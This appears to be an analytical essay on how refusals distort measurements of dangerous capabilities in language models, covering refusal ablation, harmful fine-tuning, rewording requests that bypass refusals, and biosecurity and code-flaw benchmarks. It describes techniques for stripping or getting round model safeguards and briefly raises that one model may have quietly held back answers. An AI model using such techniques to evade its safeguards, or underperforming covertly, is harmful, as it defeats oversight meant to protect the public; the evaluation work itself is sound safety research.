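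Compliance rose sharply in the Llama family after refusals were removed. Four of the six original models complied with 3% of the requests or fewer. The other two both have 70B parameters. Llama-3.3-70B complied with 18%, and the older Llama-3.1-70B, which is not in the table, with 39%. The paper's summary gives compliance after removal as up to 95%, but its detailed results show 98–100% for ablated models of 7B and above.

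A tester who had only the original Llama models would conclude that the 405B model is about as harmless as the 3B. A tester who had only the original Qwen models would see danger fall from 50% at 1.5B to 18% at 72B, because compliance dropped from 75% to 21% while accuracy rose, as in the three invented models.

### What the index adds to accuracy

The study's main finding is that the safety gap, the difference in index between original and ablated models, widens with model size. But the gap can widen without any growth in capability, because larger original models refuse more. From the 1.5B Qwen to the 72B, the gap grew by 55 points. About 22 of those points came from a higher index in the ablated models, and the other 33 came from a lower index in the originals.

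Even with refusals removed, the index combines trends in accuracy and compliance. It rose from 33% to 68% between the fine-tuned 1B and 405B Llama models. Accuracy grew by a factor of 1.5 and compliance by a factor of 1.4, so nearly half of the proportional growth came from compliance. Accuracy alone is therefore the better estimate of latent capability.

The compliance figure may also partly measure ability. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains that its grader measures capability as well as willingness, and Dombrowski and colleagues used that grader to decide whether a response complied. If vague answers lowered the compliance figure, the index counts ability twice and exaggerates how much ability grows with model size. A possible sign of this is that fine-tuning the smallest Qwen model on examples of compliance lowered its compliance from 74% to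 51% and the quality of its trivia answers from 69% to 55%. Training a model to comply is unlikely to make it more reluctant, so worse answers are the likelier explanation for the drop in compliance.

A further problem is that accuracy and compliance come from different questions. What matters is how many dangerous requests a model both accepts and gets right:

$$P(\text{accepts and right}) = P(\text{accepts}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepts})$$

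The index replaces the last term with accuracy on multiple-choice questions that models rarely refuse. For this to work, a model must be as good at the requests it accepts as at those it refuses, and bounds like Manski's show how much depends on that. If a model has the ability for a share a of the requests and accepts a share c, then the share it both accepts and can do is at least a + c − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and c. For the ablated Llama models, the bounds are:

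| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Accepts and can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 56% | 67% | 23–56% |
| Llama 3B | 66% | 85% | 51–66% |
| Llama 8B | 74% | 98% | 72–74% |
| Llama 70B (3.3) | 82% | 99% | 81–82% |

The ranges for 1B and 3B overlap, but those for 8B and 70B are entirely above both. So the rise does not depend on assuming that ability and compliance are unrelated.

It does depend on multiple-choice accuracy carrying over to dangerous open-ended requests, and no bound removes that dependence. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their index is too high if models are less capable on dangerous questions. A web summary by the same team, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), describes the requests as rephrased WMDP questions, which would link the two measurements more closely, but the paper describes a separately generated set.

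### Reading an answer from a model that would refuse

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To score a model that might decline a multiple-choice question, Dombrowski and colleagues compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply and took the most probable letter as its answer. Suppose a model gives 60% to "I", the start of "I can't help with that", 25% to B and 5% to each of the other letters. It would probably refuse if it wrote a full reply, but the method records B.

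*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with written answers and found that they often disagreed in models trained to follow instructions. It raised particular doubts about using these probabilities on sensitive topics, where refusals are likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers generally scored better on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, so first-token probabilities may understate models' knowledge. Neither paper establishes whether they understate it more for small models than for large ones, which would make the rise in scores with model size look steeper than it is.

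On WMDP, though, the method seldom has a refusal to override, because multiple-choice questions rarely prompt one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* traced this to the instruction to reply with a letter. It examined questions that Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the Safety Gap study, mostly refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. On these questions, adding the instruction cut the probability of a refusal's first word from about 0.5 to 0.05. The correct letter became likely in the model's middle layers, and the build-up that precedes an open-ended refusal never appeared.

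That supports the accuracy figures, but those figures are a weak test of whether removing refusals damaged the models, because a model could keep its knowledge and still lose some of its ability to explain a procedure.

### How much of the score is guessing

Lucky guesses inflate the accuracy figures, and they inflate the 1B model's 57% more than the 405B model's 85%, because the larger model has fewer questions left to guess. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate of g, then

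$$\text{accuracy} = k + (1-k)\,g \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - g}{1 - g}$$

Setting g to 25%, the rate for random guessing, gives knowledge of 43% for the 1B model and 80% for the 405B model. That is an increase by a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.5 for the raw scores. The correction matters more for the other two subjects. Chemistry scores rise from 40% to 73% before the correction and from 20% to 64% after it, while cybersecurity scores rise from 36% to 62% before and from 15% to 49% after. The index doesn't correct for guessing, so a model with no knowledge that complied with every request would score 25% for effective dangerous capabilities.

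A guessing rate of 25% is too low for the biology questions because their answer options contain clues. The longest option is correct on 42% of them, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues showed three models only the answer options, without the questions. The models still picked the right one 50–55% of the time, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273. The researchers also trained a 6.9B model on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. It still scored 40%, although it may have learned some of the relevant biology elsewhere in the data.

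The rise depends heavily on which rate one chooses:

| Assumed guessing rate | Known by Llama 1B | Known by Llama 405B | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 85% | ×1.5 |
| 25% (chance) | 43% | 80% | ×1.9 |
| 42% (longest option) | 26% | 74% | ×2.9 |
| 50% (options only, lowest of three models) | 14% | 70% | ×5.0 |

These rows are calculated as if both models guess equally well, but a larger model may be better at exploiting clues, in which case the correction narrows the gap between them instead of widening it. Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 82% in the Safety Gap study, got 55% in O'Brien and colleagues' options-only test. If it guesses at that rate while the 1B model guesses at random, knowledge would rise from 43% to only 60%, a gain of 17 points instead of the 25 in the raw scores.

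Guessing could explain the whole rise only if the 70B model guessed right on about 69% of the questions it doesn't know. It scored well below that, 55%, when shown only the answer options, and even 55% probably overstates how well it guesses. *BenchMarker* (2026) points out that a model can sometimes work out the missing question from the options, which takes real knowledge of the subject. Guessing therefore makes the size of the rise very uncertain, but is unlikely to account for all of it.

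### What fine-tuning damages

The trivia questions are a better test of damage than WMDP because they require written answers. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost 10 to 30 percentage points of quality, with smaller losses in larger models. Ablation cost almost nothing. The fine-tuned versions here are the ones trained on harmful examples:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Ablated |
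|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 80% | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3B | 89% | 74% | 87% |
| Llama 8B | 93% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 70B (3.3) | 97% | 84% | 98% |
| Llama 405B | 97% | 92% | none |

The loss doesn't shrink steadily as model size increases, since the 8B model lost as much as the 1B. But from the smallest model to the largest, quality rises by 17 points in the originals and by 34 in the fine-tuned versions, so measuring only the fine-tuned models would overestimate how much quality grows with size by a factor of two.

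A test of written answers to dangerous requests could suffer the same distortion. The 1B model kept 73% of its original quality and the 405B model kept 95%. If test scores shrank in those proportions, a capability that grew by half from the 1B model to the 405B model would appear to have almost doubled. This problem doesn't affect the accuracy figures, because those answers are single letters. It may affect the compliance figures if the grader marked vague answers down.

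The ablated models are therefore the safer evidence for a trend, even though the largest in the Llama family is 70B. Outside evidence supports this. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) ablated six models of 8B to 32B and gave them 1,000 MMLU questions. Scores changed by at most 2.1 points, and four of the six rose slightly. But neither this test nor the trivia questions cover long tasks.

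### Asking for a flaw in safe code

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, measured refusal and success on the same requests, which avoided the problem of separate question sets. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming version of the Qwen family, at 3B, 7B and 14B parameters. They asked each model to rewrite a safe Python program so that it contained an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database through an input such as a login form. Security researchers want many examples of flawed code to train software that detects flaws.

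Of the 70 programs, 20 came from PromSec, a collection of longer web applications, and 50 came from SafeCoder, which has mostly short snippets. The researchers made an altered version of each model using the same kind of edit as refusal ablation. The original and altered models each attempted every program three times, for a total of 1,260 attempts. Three automatic scanners searched the results for the flaw, and two of the researchers reviewed any code they flagged. Code that no scanner flagged counted as a failure.

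The table shows each original model's observed score beside the score after refusals are removed, which estimates latent capability. The worst-case bounds use only the original model's results.

| Size | Programs | Refused by original | Observed score | Worst-case bounds | Score with refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | PromSec | 0% | 32% | 32% | 25% |
| 7B | PromSec | 73% | 22% | 22–95% | 90% |
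| 14B | PromSec | 100% | 0% | 0–100% | 88% |
| 3B | SafeCoder | 7% | 50% | 50–57% | 48% |
| 7B | SafeCoder | 5% | 94% | 94–99% | 89% |
| 14B | SafeCoder | 100% | 0% | 0–100% | 97% |

On PromSec the trend reverses, with observed success falling from 32% to zero as the models grow while success with refusals removed rises from 25% to about 90%. On SafeCoder the observed score almost doubles from 3B to 7B and then drops to zero. An analyst who attributed the 14B model's zero to alignment would be right about the original model but would learn nothing about its ability. The 14B model refused all 210 of its requests, so a statistical correction had no attempted answers to use.

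Part of the rise was visible before anyone altered a model. On SafeCoder, the lowest possible score for the 7B model is 94% and the highest possible for the 3B is 57%. The 7B model must therefore score at least 37 points higher, whether or not the edit damaged either model.

The 7B model refused 73% of the requests involving PromSec's longer applications but only 5% of those involving SafeCoder's short snippets, even though both sets used the same kind of instruction. Carleo and colleagues suspect that longer applications look more like the harmful examples from the model's training. A tester who used only short snippets would have concluded that the model hardly ever refuses.

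### Did the edit change the models' ability?

The SafeCoder results for the 7B model offer a rare check on whether removing refusals changes only a model's willingness, because the original model already attempted nearly every request. The original succeeded on 94% of requests (141 of 150 attempts) and the altered version on 89% (134 of 150). If the edit had changed only willingness, the altered model should have scored at least 94%. The shortfall of about five points could be chance, since the altered model's score varied from run to run with a standard deviation of nearly six points. But with so few attempts, the data are also compatible with a real loss of ten points.

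The 3B model allows the same comparison because it seldom refused either collection. It also did worse after the edit, by seven points on PromSec and two on SafeCoder. Across the three cases with few refusals, successes fell from 235 to 221 of 360 attempts, or about four points. The edit may therefore reduce performance a little, in which case the scores after removal slightly understate latent capability. That loss would be small compared with the gap of 41 to 65 points between the 3B and 7B models.

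On PromSec, the original 7B model answered 16 of 60 attempts and succeeded on 13, a refusal-corrected score of 81%. The altered version scored 90%. Dropping the refusals would have given roughly the right answer here, though the 95% interval for 13 out of 16 is wide, from 57% to 93%.

Other checks also suggest that the edit left the models largely intact. At least 93% of the altered models' outputs were valid Python, and the edit shifted predictions on a separate set of prompts by about the same amount at all three model sizes. The similar shifts matter because uneven damage could distort the trend across sizes, and fine-tuning in the Safety Gap study damaged smaller models most.

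### How far the code results reach

Despite what its description suggests, the human review apparently rejected none of the outputs that scanners flagged, since scanners flagged 473 of the 630 outputs from altered models and the reported successes also total 473. Some of these could be false alarms. Only Bandit flagged 125 of them, and it looks for suspicious patterns in a program's text without checking whether an attacker could reach them. Excluding those 125 lowers the success rates, pooled over both collections, to 28% for the 3B model, 70% for the 7B and 69% for the 14B, but the jump from 3B to 7B remains.

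The difference between the 3B and 7B models also holds despite the small sample. Even if PromSec counts as only 20 observations per model, one for each program, the 95% interval is 11% to 47% for the 3B model and 70% to 97% for the 7B model.

Compression may account for some of the 3B model's weakness. To run everything on a laptop, Carleo and colleagues stored each model weight in only about 4 bits, and they warn that this could hurt the smallest model most. Still, its failures look like a lack of skill. It often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part. With refusals removed, such failures are better evidence of a real limit than a refusal would be, though the model might have shown more ability with another prompt or further training.

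The rise levels off between 7B and 14B. The 14B model scored seven points higher than the 7B model on SafeCoder and two points lower on PromSec. Both models succeeded on about nine programs in ten, which left almost no room to show a difference. The flaw is a textbook one that takes only a small edit to insert. A harder flaw might have separated the two models, but the study tested only this one, in one programming language. Its evidence that capability grows with size therefore comes only from the increase between 3B and 7B in one developer's models.

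## Thirty-two models asked for toxin-like protein sequences

Outsiders can't remove the refusals from GPT-5 or Claude, as they can from Llama and Qwen, so comparisons of commercial models usually test them with their refusals intact. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, using SPIKE-Bench, which came out in August 2026. They sent 631 requests for toxin-like proteins once to each of 32 models, using providers' interfaces for 15 and downloaded weights for 17. They concluded, nearly the reverse of aiXamine, that the danger is "driven primarily by biological generation capability rather than safety alignment".

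### From a request to a final rate

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. Quan and colleagues took 631 known toxins from a public database, had a language model turn each entry into a description of a protein with certain properties, and asked the tested models to reply with a sequence. Ordinary safety tests judge the text of a reply, which doesn't work here because a toxin looks much like a meaningless string of letters. Five language models tried to pick out the dangerous sequences, and the best found 56 of 320.

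The researchers therefore passed each reply through filters:

- **Compliance.** A language model trained for the purpose sorts refusals from answers.
- **Plausibility.** The answer must contain a string of 15 to 1,024 amino-acid letters, which the paper calls a valid sequence. Specialised protein models then estimate how closely it resembles natural proteins and how confidently they can predict its folded shape. To pass, it must fall within the range of most of the natural toxins.
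- **Predicted toxicity.** A classifier predicts from the proportions of the amino acids whether the protein is toxic.

The final rate, which the paper calls the Functional Harmfulness Rate, is the share of all 631 requests that end in a sequence that passes everything. It can be written as a product:

$$\text{final rate} = P(\text{answers}) \times P(\text{valid} \mid \text{answers}) \times P(\text{passes the rest} \mid \text{valid})$$

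The final rate counts refusals as failures, so it is an observed score. It ranged from 0% for three models to 50.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with a median of 11.4%.

### No laboratory made these proteins

Quan and colleagues made none of the proteins, to avoid creating verified harmful ones. Passing the filters doesn't establish that anyone could produce the protein, that it would fold, or that it would poison anything, so Gemini 3 Flash's 50.7% doesn't mean that half its replies were working toxins. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI tools to redesign harmless proteins and tested the results in the laboratory. Redesigned proteins with predicted structures close to the original did not necessarily keep its activity.

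The filters also never check whether a sequence matches the request. A model that gave the same plausible toxin every time would score 100%.

To be useful for comparing models, the final rate only has to rise with real skill, and some evidence suggests that it does. The researchers generated 1,893 random sequences with the lengths and amino-acid proportions of natural toxins, and none passed all the filters. The plausibility filter accounted for nearly all of these rejections, since the toxicity classifier alone flagged 57% of the random sequences as toxic. Natural toxins provide a rough ceiling for the rate. About 83% of them pass the plausibility filter and 93% the toxicity filter, so a model that copied them all out would score around 77% if the two filters err independently. Some of the models' success does come from copying. Among the sequences that passed the plausibility filter, 22%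 were more than 90% identical to a known toxin over the matching stretch.

The scores depend heavily on where the researchers set the cutoffs. With a stricter cutoff for folding confidence, Gemini 3 Flash falls only from 50.7% to 42.2%, but OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B falls from 43.3% to 16.6%. GPT-4o scores slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3 with the looser cutoff, at 25.2% against 24.4%, but lower with the stricter one, at 4.8% against 7.8%. Quan and colleagues defend the looser cutoff by arguing that the stricter one would reject a third of the natural toxins. That is a fair reason to use it, but it doesn't make small gaps between models more meaningful.

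### The argument for capability

Across all 32 models, the rank correlation between refusal rate and final rate was −0.05, so a model's refusal rate was almost no help in predicting its rank. Five models refused more than 90% of requests and scored close to zero. Without them, the correlation was +0.47, so models that refused more also tended to produce more toxin-like sequences. Quan and colleagues suggest that more capable models trigger more refusals but still succeed when they answer. The final rate had a correlation of 0.82 with the share of requests that yielded a valid sequence, which the paper uses to measure biological capability.

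They sort the models into three groups:

| Group | Models | Refusal rate | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-dominated | 5 | above 90% | at most 1.1% |
| Capability-limited | 9 | at most 90% | below 5% |
| Elevated risk | 18 | at most 90% | 5% or more |

A model can move from the second group to the third by becoming more capable, and a test that only counts refusals would not detect the change. Worst-case bounds support the second group's label. None of its nine models refused more than 5.9% of requests, so none would score above 7% even if it had succeeded on every request it refused. The same bounds are nearly useless for the first group, whose capability could be almost anything.

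### A capability measure that includes refusals

The 0.82 is weaker evidence than it looks because Quan and colleagues calculate the valid rate over all requests, so every refusal lowers it, whatever the model's capability. GPT-5's valid rate is 1.7%, about the same as the 2.1% of Ministral-3-14B, a small model from Mistral. But Ministral refused nothing and mostly failed to produce a sequence, whereas GPT-5 refused 97.5% of requests and produced a valid sequence in about 11 of its 16 answers.

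The paper uses a partial correlation to estimate how valid rate and final rate would be related if refusal rates were held constant. The result is again 0.82. This adjustment was unlikely to lower the figure, because it only accounts for a steady upward or downward relationship between refusal rate and final rate. The final rate actually rises with refusal rate at first, then falls sharply once refusals exceed 90%, so the overall correlation between the two is near zero.

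A better adjustment removes refusals from both measures by dividing the valid rate and the final rate by the share of requests each model answered. For the 27 models that refused less than 90% of requests, the correlation recalculated this way from the published table is 0.81, so refusals did not create it.

A second problem is that the valid rate caps the final rate, because only valid sequences can pass the remaining filters. Quan and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the cap is loose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, produced valid sequences for 79.4% of requests but had a final rate of only 11.1%. However, a loose cap can still produce a strong correlation between the two rates, just as pupils who attempt more exam questions tend to get more right.

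Models that produced valid sequences more often did not produce better ones, as they should have if the valid rate measured skill in biology. Across the 27 models in the published table, the correlation between the share of answers that were valid and the share of valid sequences that passed the other filters is −0.01. Leaving out the five models with 20 or fewer valid sequences raises it only to 0.07. The strong correlation in the paper therefore comes from the way its two measures overlap. This makes sense because validity requires so little that nearly all the random sequences were valid too. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest valid rate, 86%, but only about a fifth of its valid sequences passed the remaining filters, compared with three fifths for GPT-OSS-20B, which had a valid rate of 30%.

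### What the table shows about capability

The conclusion still holds for most of the models, on simpler evidence. Ten models refused nothing, so refusals can't explain why their final rates ranged from 0% to 24.4%. Among all 27 models below the 90% line, the share of requests answered varied by less than a factor of two, from 58% to 100%, while success on answered requests ranged from 0% to 54%. Most of the variation in their final rates must therefore come from how often they succeeded when they answered.

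For the other five, refusals determined the result. GPT-5 answered only one request in forty, so its final rate would have been tiny however good its answers were. The more models in a sample that refuse most requests, the more the final rate appears to depend on alignment rather than capability. This may be one reason studies disagree about what drives risk.

Capability on this test also grew with model size. Four families in the table come in more than one size, and their members refused so little that the worst-case bounds are narrow:

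| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 20B: 18.4–20.1% | 120B: 43.3–46.0% |
| Llama 3 | 8B: 6.3–6.5% | 70B: 12.7% |
| Qwen3 | 14B: 3.5–6.4% | 30B: 11.6–16.0% |
| Ministral 3 | 8B: 0.0% | 14B: 1.4% |

In every pair, the larger model's lowest possible score is above the smaller model's highest possible score. The rise therefore doesn't depend on any assumption about the refused requests, and sampling error is unlikely to explain it. Qwen3-8B, at 2.1%, also fits the pattern, although its gap to the 14B model is small enough to be due to chance.

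This adds to the evidence from Carleo and colleagues, whose trend came from one developer's models, but the comparisons are imperfect. The two Llama models come from different releases, 3.1 and 3.3. Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so its size is hard to compare with that of other models. The researchers also limited the downloaded models to 2,048 tokens per reply. A model that reasons at length could run out of tokens before answering, which may be why QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, produced a valid sequence for only 7% of requests. The limit may also have lowered the Qwen3 models' results.

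Nor does a newer model always do better. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 18.4% and refused almost nothing, while its predecessor DeepSeek-V3 scored 24.4%.

### Equal scores, unequal models

Quan and colleagues use GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3 to show that refusal rates are uninformative. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of requests and had a final rate of 24.1%, while DeepSeek-V3 refused none and had a final rate of 24.4%. The comparison shows that models with very different refusal rates can have nearly the same observed score, but not that these two models are equally capable.

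GPT-5.2 succeeded on about 152 of the 364 requests it answered, a refusal-corrected score of 42%. DeepSeek-V3 answered everything, so its corrected score is still 24%. The table gives the same calculation for other models, with worst-case bounds:

| Model | Requests answered | Observed score | Worst-case bounds | Refusal-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 589 | 50.7% | 50.7–57.4% | 54% |
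| GPT-OSS-120B | 614 | 43.3% | 43.3–46.0% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 364 | 24.1% | 24.1–66.4% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 491 | 31.2% | 31.2–53.4% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 631 | 24.4% | 24.4% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 598 | 11.1% | 11.1–16.3% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 1.1% | 1.1–99.4% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 16 | 0.3% | 0.3–97.8% | 13% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 49 | 0.3% | 0.3–92.5% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0.0% | 0–100% | none |

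The bounds for GPT-5.2 run from 24.1% to 66.4%, so it could be slightly less capable than DeepSeek-V3. That would require GPT-5.2 to fail at least 266 of the 267 requests it refused, even though it succeeded on two in five of those it answered. Such a pattern of refusals would be very strange, so GPT-5.2 is almost certainly the more capable of the two on this measure, though the size of its lead is uncertain.

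The correction also strengthens the correlation between refusing and succeeding that Quan and colleagues noticed among the 27 models, from 0.47 with final rates to about 0.56 with refusal-corrected scores. Counting refusals as failures had understated the capability of the models that refused more often.

### When a model answers only a handful

GPT-5's corrected score comes from about 2 successes in 16 answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from about 7 in 11. Both samples are too small for the usual error-bar formula. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed in simulations that this formula gives ranges that are too narrow on small tests and can include impossible values. For GPT-5, it gives a range of −4% to 29%. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The 95% Wilson interval is 4% to 36% for GPT-5 and 35% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

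Even these wide intervals account only for chance, and they are valid only if the answered requests are a random sample of all 631. That is doubtful for a model that rejects all but 2% of them. Quan and colleagues trained a classifier to block dangerous protein requests, and it caught all but seven of the 631. Those seven described proteins that also have ordinary uses in medicine or industry. One of GPT-5's two successes was on one of these seven, which would have had about a 2% chance of happening if its successes had fallen at random. GPT-5 may therefore have answered mainly the requests that looked harmless.

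Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 64% success rate is suspicious for another reason. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused only 5% of requests and succeeded on 12% of the rest. If the older model had the same ability, the chance of seven or more successes in eleven random attempts would be below one in ten thousand. Either Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better at this task than its successor, or the requests it answered were unusually easy for it.

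Mistakes in sorting refusals from answers also matter more for these models. The automatic judge missed about 7% of the refusals in a sample of 200 replies that two people labelled by hand. Quan and colleagues estimate that such errors shift a model's final rate by at most 1.5 points. But when a model has only 16 or 49 supposed answers, a few missed refusals can make up a large share of them. Only about 29 of GPT-5-Mini's 49 answers contained a valid sequence. If the other 20 were all missed refusals, its corrected score would be 7% instead of 4%.

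### The same requests in other words

A second run with fewer refusals can test whether the answered requests were representative. Quan and colleagues picked 50 requests at random and had a language model reword each in four styles, to see whether refusals depended on wording. They then gave the reworded requests to seven models.

With the original wording, GPT-5 had a final rate of 2% on these 50 requests and GPT-5-Mini had 0%. After rewording, GPT-5 scored between 40% and 52% and GPT-5-Mini between 24% and 58%, depending on the style. Both went from near the bottom of the table to the level of the highest-scoring models.

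The peaks of 52% and 58% overstate the change a little, because the best of four noisy results tends to be a lucky one. The averages over the four styles, 46.5% and 42%, are still far above the refusal-corrected scores of 13% and 4%. GPT-5-Mini's lowest result, 24%, is also above 14%, the upper end of the 95% interval for its corrected score. Unless the rewording itself made the task much easier, these models' results on the requests they answered in the original test were a poor guide to how they would have done on the ones they refused.

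One way to narrow worst-case bounds is to assume that a model would do no better on refused tasks than on answered ones. For GPT-5, that assumption would have put the upper limit on capability at 13%. The reworded results suggest that this limit was too low and that GPT-5 mostly refused requests it could have fulfilled. A possible explanation is that the harmless-looking requests were harder. Models generally did worse on large proteins than on small ones, and if large proteins more often had mild descriptions, a model that answered only those requests would look less capable than it was. GPT-5 may also have held back on some answers without saying so.

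GPT-5.2's corrected score of 42% is less vulnerable to this problem because it is based on more than half the requests, but it could also be too low.

### Whether rewording changed the task

Rewording the requests may have changed both how often the models refused and how well they did the task. Quan and colleagues could have checked this by rewording harmless requests, but they used their 300 harmless protein requests only to count refusals.

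The next best evidence comes from the three models in the rewording test that had answered most of the original requests: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. Each was tested with four styles, and the final rate fell in ten of the twelve comparisons. The average dropped from 40% to 32%. The largest gain was eight points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some of that could come from fewer refusals, since it refused 22% of requests in the main test. So if rewording changed the task, it made the task harder more often than easier. A change in the task could explain GPT-5's results only if rewording made it much easier for GPT-5 while making it harder for most of the others.

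Some of the rewordings also left out biological detail, and a separate experiment suggests that less detail lowers scores. Quan and colleagues rewrote 100 requests at four levels of detail. Between the most and least detailed versions, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 38% to 31%, DeepSeek-V3's from 33% to 18% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 17% to 4%. On this evidence, the reworded scores of the two GPT-5 models are more likely to understate their ability than to overstate it.

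In the same experiment, GPT-OSS-120B scored only 17% on even the most detailed version of the requests, compared with 43% on the full benchmark, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 33%, compared with 24%. The researchers caution that the 100 rewritten requests are not a replication of the full test. Still, a 26-point gap is too large to be sampling error, and it shows that rewording requests can change a model's score substantially. The paper doesn't give refusal rates for these versions, so we can't tell whether GPT-OSS-120B refused more often, produced worse sequences, or both.

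A request with less detail may also not be the same task, because it allows more answers. The filters accept any plausible toxin-like sequence, whether or not it has the properties in the original description. GPT-5's 52% is therefore good evidence that it can produce sequences that pass the filters, but weaker evidence that it can design the particular proteins in the 631 requests.

### Zero before and after

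Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on the 50 requests in every style. Quan and colleagues take this as a sign of robust alignment. It is a good result for the safeguards as they stood, but it doesn't show what the models could do if the safeguards failed. A second wording narrows the bounds only if it gets more answers, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the bounds are still 0% and 100%.

The refusals may have come from a provider's filter rather than the model. Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused every request about the most dangerous class of proteins and a third of those about harmless proteins. They attributed the refusals they got from Anthropic's models to how they accessed the models. If a provider filter also blocked the requests in SPIKE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 never attempted any of them, and its score of zero reflects the filter rather than the model's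 ability.

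## SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 and its correction for refusals

OpenAI switched off its provider filters for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which kept them from distorting the results when SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Both versions still refused requests as they had been trained to, so SecureBio corrected its scores for these refusals. CAISI, a US government testing centre, received a version that refused less, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety document that comes with a model).

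### Four question sets

SecureBio ran the later of the two versions on four sets of questions:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5's score | GPT-5.5 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, partly with images | 52.0% | 0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Everyday laboratory methods | 56.2% | 0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on high-concern viruses | 64.7% | 0.1% |
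| World Class Bio | Knowledge that few specialists have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

A model gets credit for a question on the virology test only if it selects every true statement and no false one, so guessing earns little. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22%. GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on the first three tests and all but one on World Class Bio, and that expert had answered only two questions. Experts often took only part of a test, so their scores, like refusal-corrected scores, can be averages over only some of the questions. If SecureBio gave experts questions from their own fields, this selection favoured them.

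### Rankings that change with the scoring

GPT-5.5 refused so few questions that its scores barely depend on how refusals are counted, but the scores of several other models depend heavily on it. On the molecular biology test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than half the questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. On the pathogen test, Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, and both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the ones they answered. If refusals counted as zeros, Opus 4 would have scored below 10% on the pathogen test and GPT-5.4 at most 65%.

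Worst-case bounds can't settle any of these comparisons, because GPT-5.5's score lies inside every range they give. Opus 4's latent capability could be anywhere from below 10% to above 96% on the pathogen test, and from below 50% to above 78% on the molecular biology test. GPT-5.4's range on the pathogen test is 42–77% if its corrected score was only just above GPT-5.5's.

World Class Bio can be examined in more detail because SecureBio gives exact corrected scores for three earlier OpenAI models, each of which refused about 16% of the questions. GPT-5.5's published score of 53.2% could either count refusals as zeros or leave them out, so the table's ranges for GPT-5.5 cover both possibilities.

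| Model | Refusals as zeros | Refusals excluded | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 53% | 63% | 53–69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 57% | 48–64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 56% | 47–63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51–53% | 53–56% | 51–58% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first or second when refusals count as zeros and last when they don't. All four ranges overlap, so the bounds don't establish either ranking.

### If models refuse the harder questions, or the easier ones

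Let q be the refusal-corrected score, m the score the model would have got on the questions it refused, and r the refusal rate. Latent capability c is then the weighted average of q and m, and the error in the corrected score is

$$q - c = r\,(q - m)$$

If a model refuses the harder questions, m is lower than q and the corrected score is too high. If it refuses the easier ones, the corrected score is too low. The error grows with the refusal rate. A 20-point difference between answered and refused questions shifts the corrected score by 3 points at a refusal rate of 16%, by 7 at 35% and by 18 at 90%.

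The formula also shows how much worse a model would have to do on the questions it refused than on those it answered to change a ranking. If GPT-5.5's capability on World Class Bio is 53.2%, GPT-5.4 leads by 4 points after the correction. It would lose that lead if it could get fewer than 32% of its refused questions right, compared with 57% of those it answered, which could easily be the case. GPT-5.2 Pro would have to fail nearly all of its refused questions to lose its lead, so that lead is more believable, though its corrected score has a margin of error of 3.8 points.

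Two findings hint at whether refused questions are harder or easier than answered ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, found that refusals depend on the wording of a request rather than the underlying biology. Questions on alarming topics are also not necessarily difficult, since GPT-5.5 got its highest score on the pathogen test, which is devoted to high-concern viruses.

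Opus 4's corrected scores still look too high. Opus 4 is almost a year older than GPT-5.5, which scored higher on the virology test than any other model SecureBio had tested. Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 only on tests where it had refused most of the questions, which would be expected if the questions it answered were easier than average.

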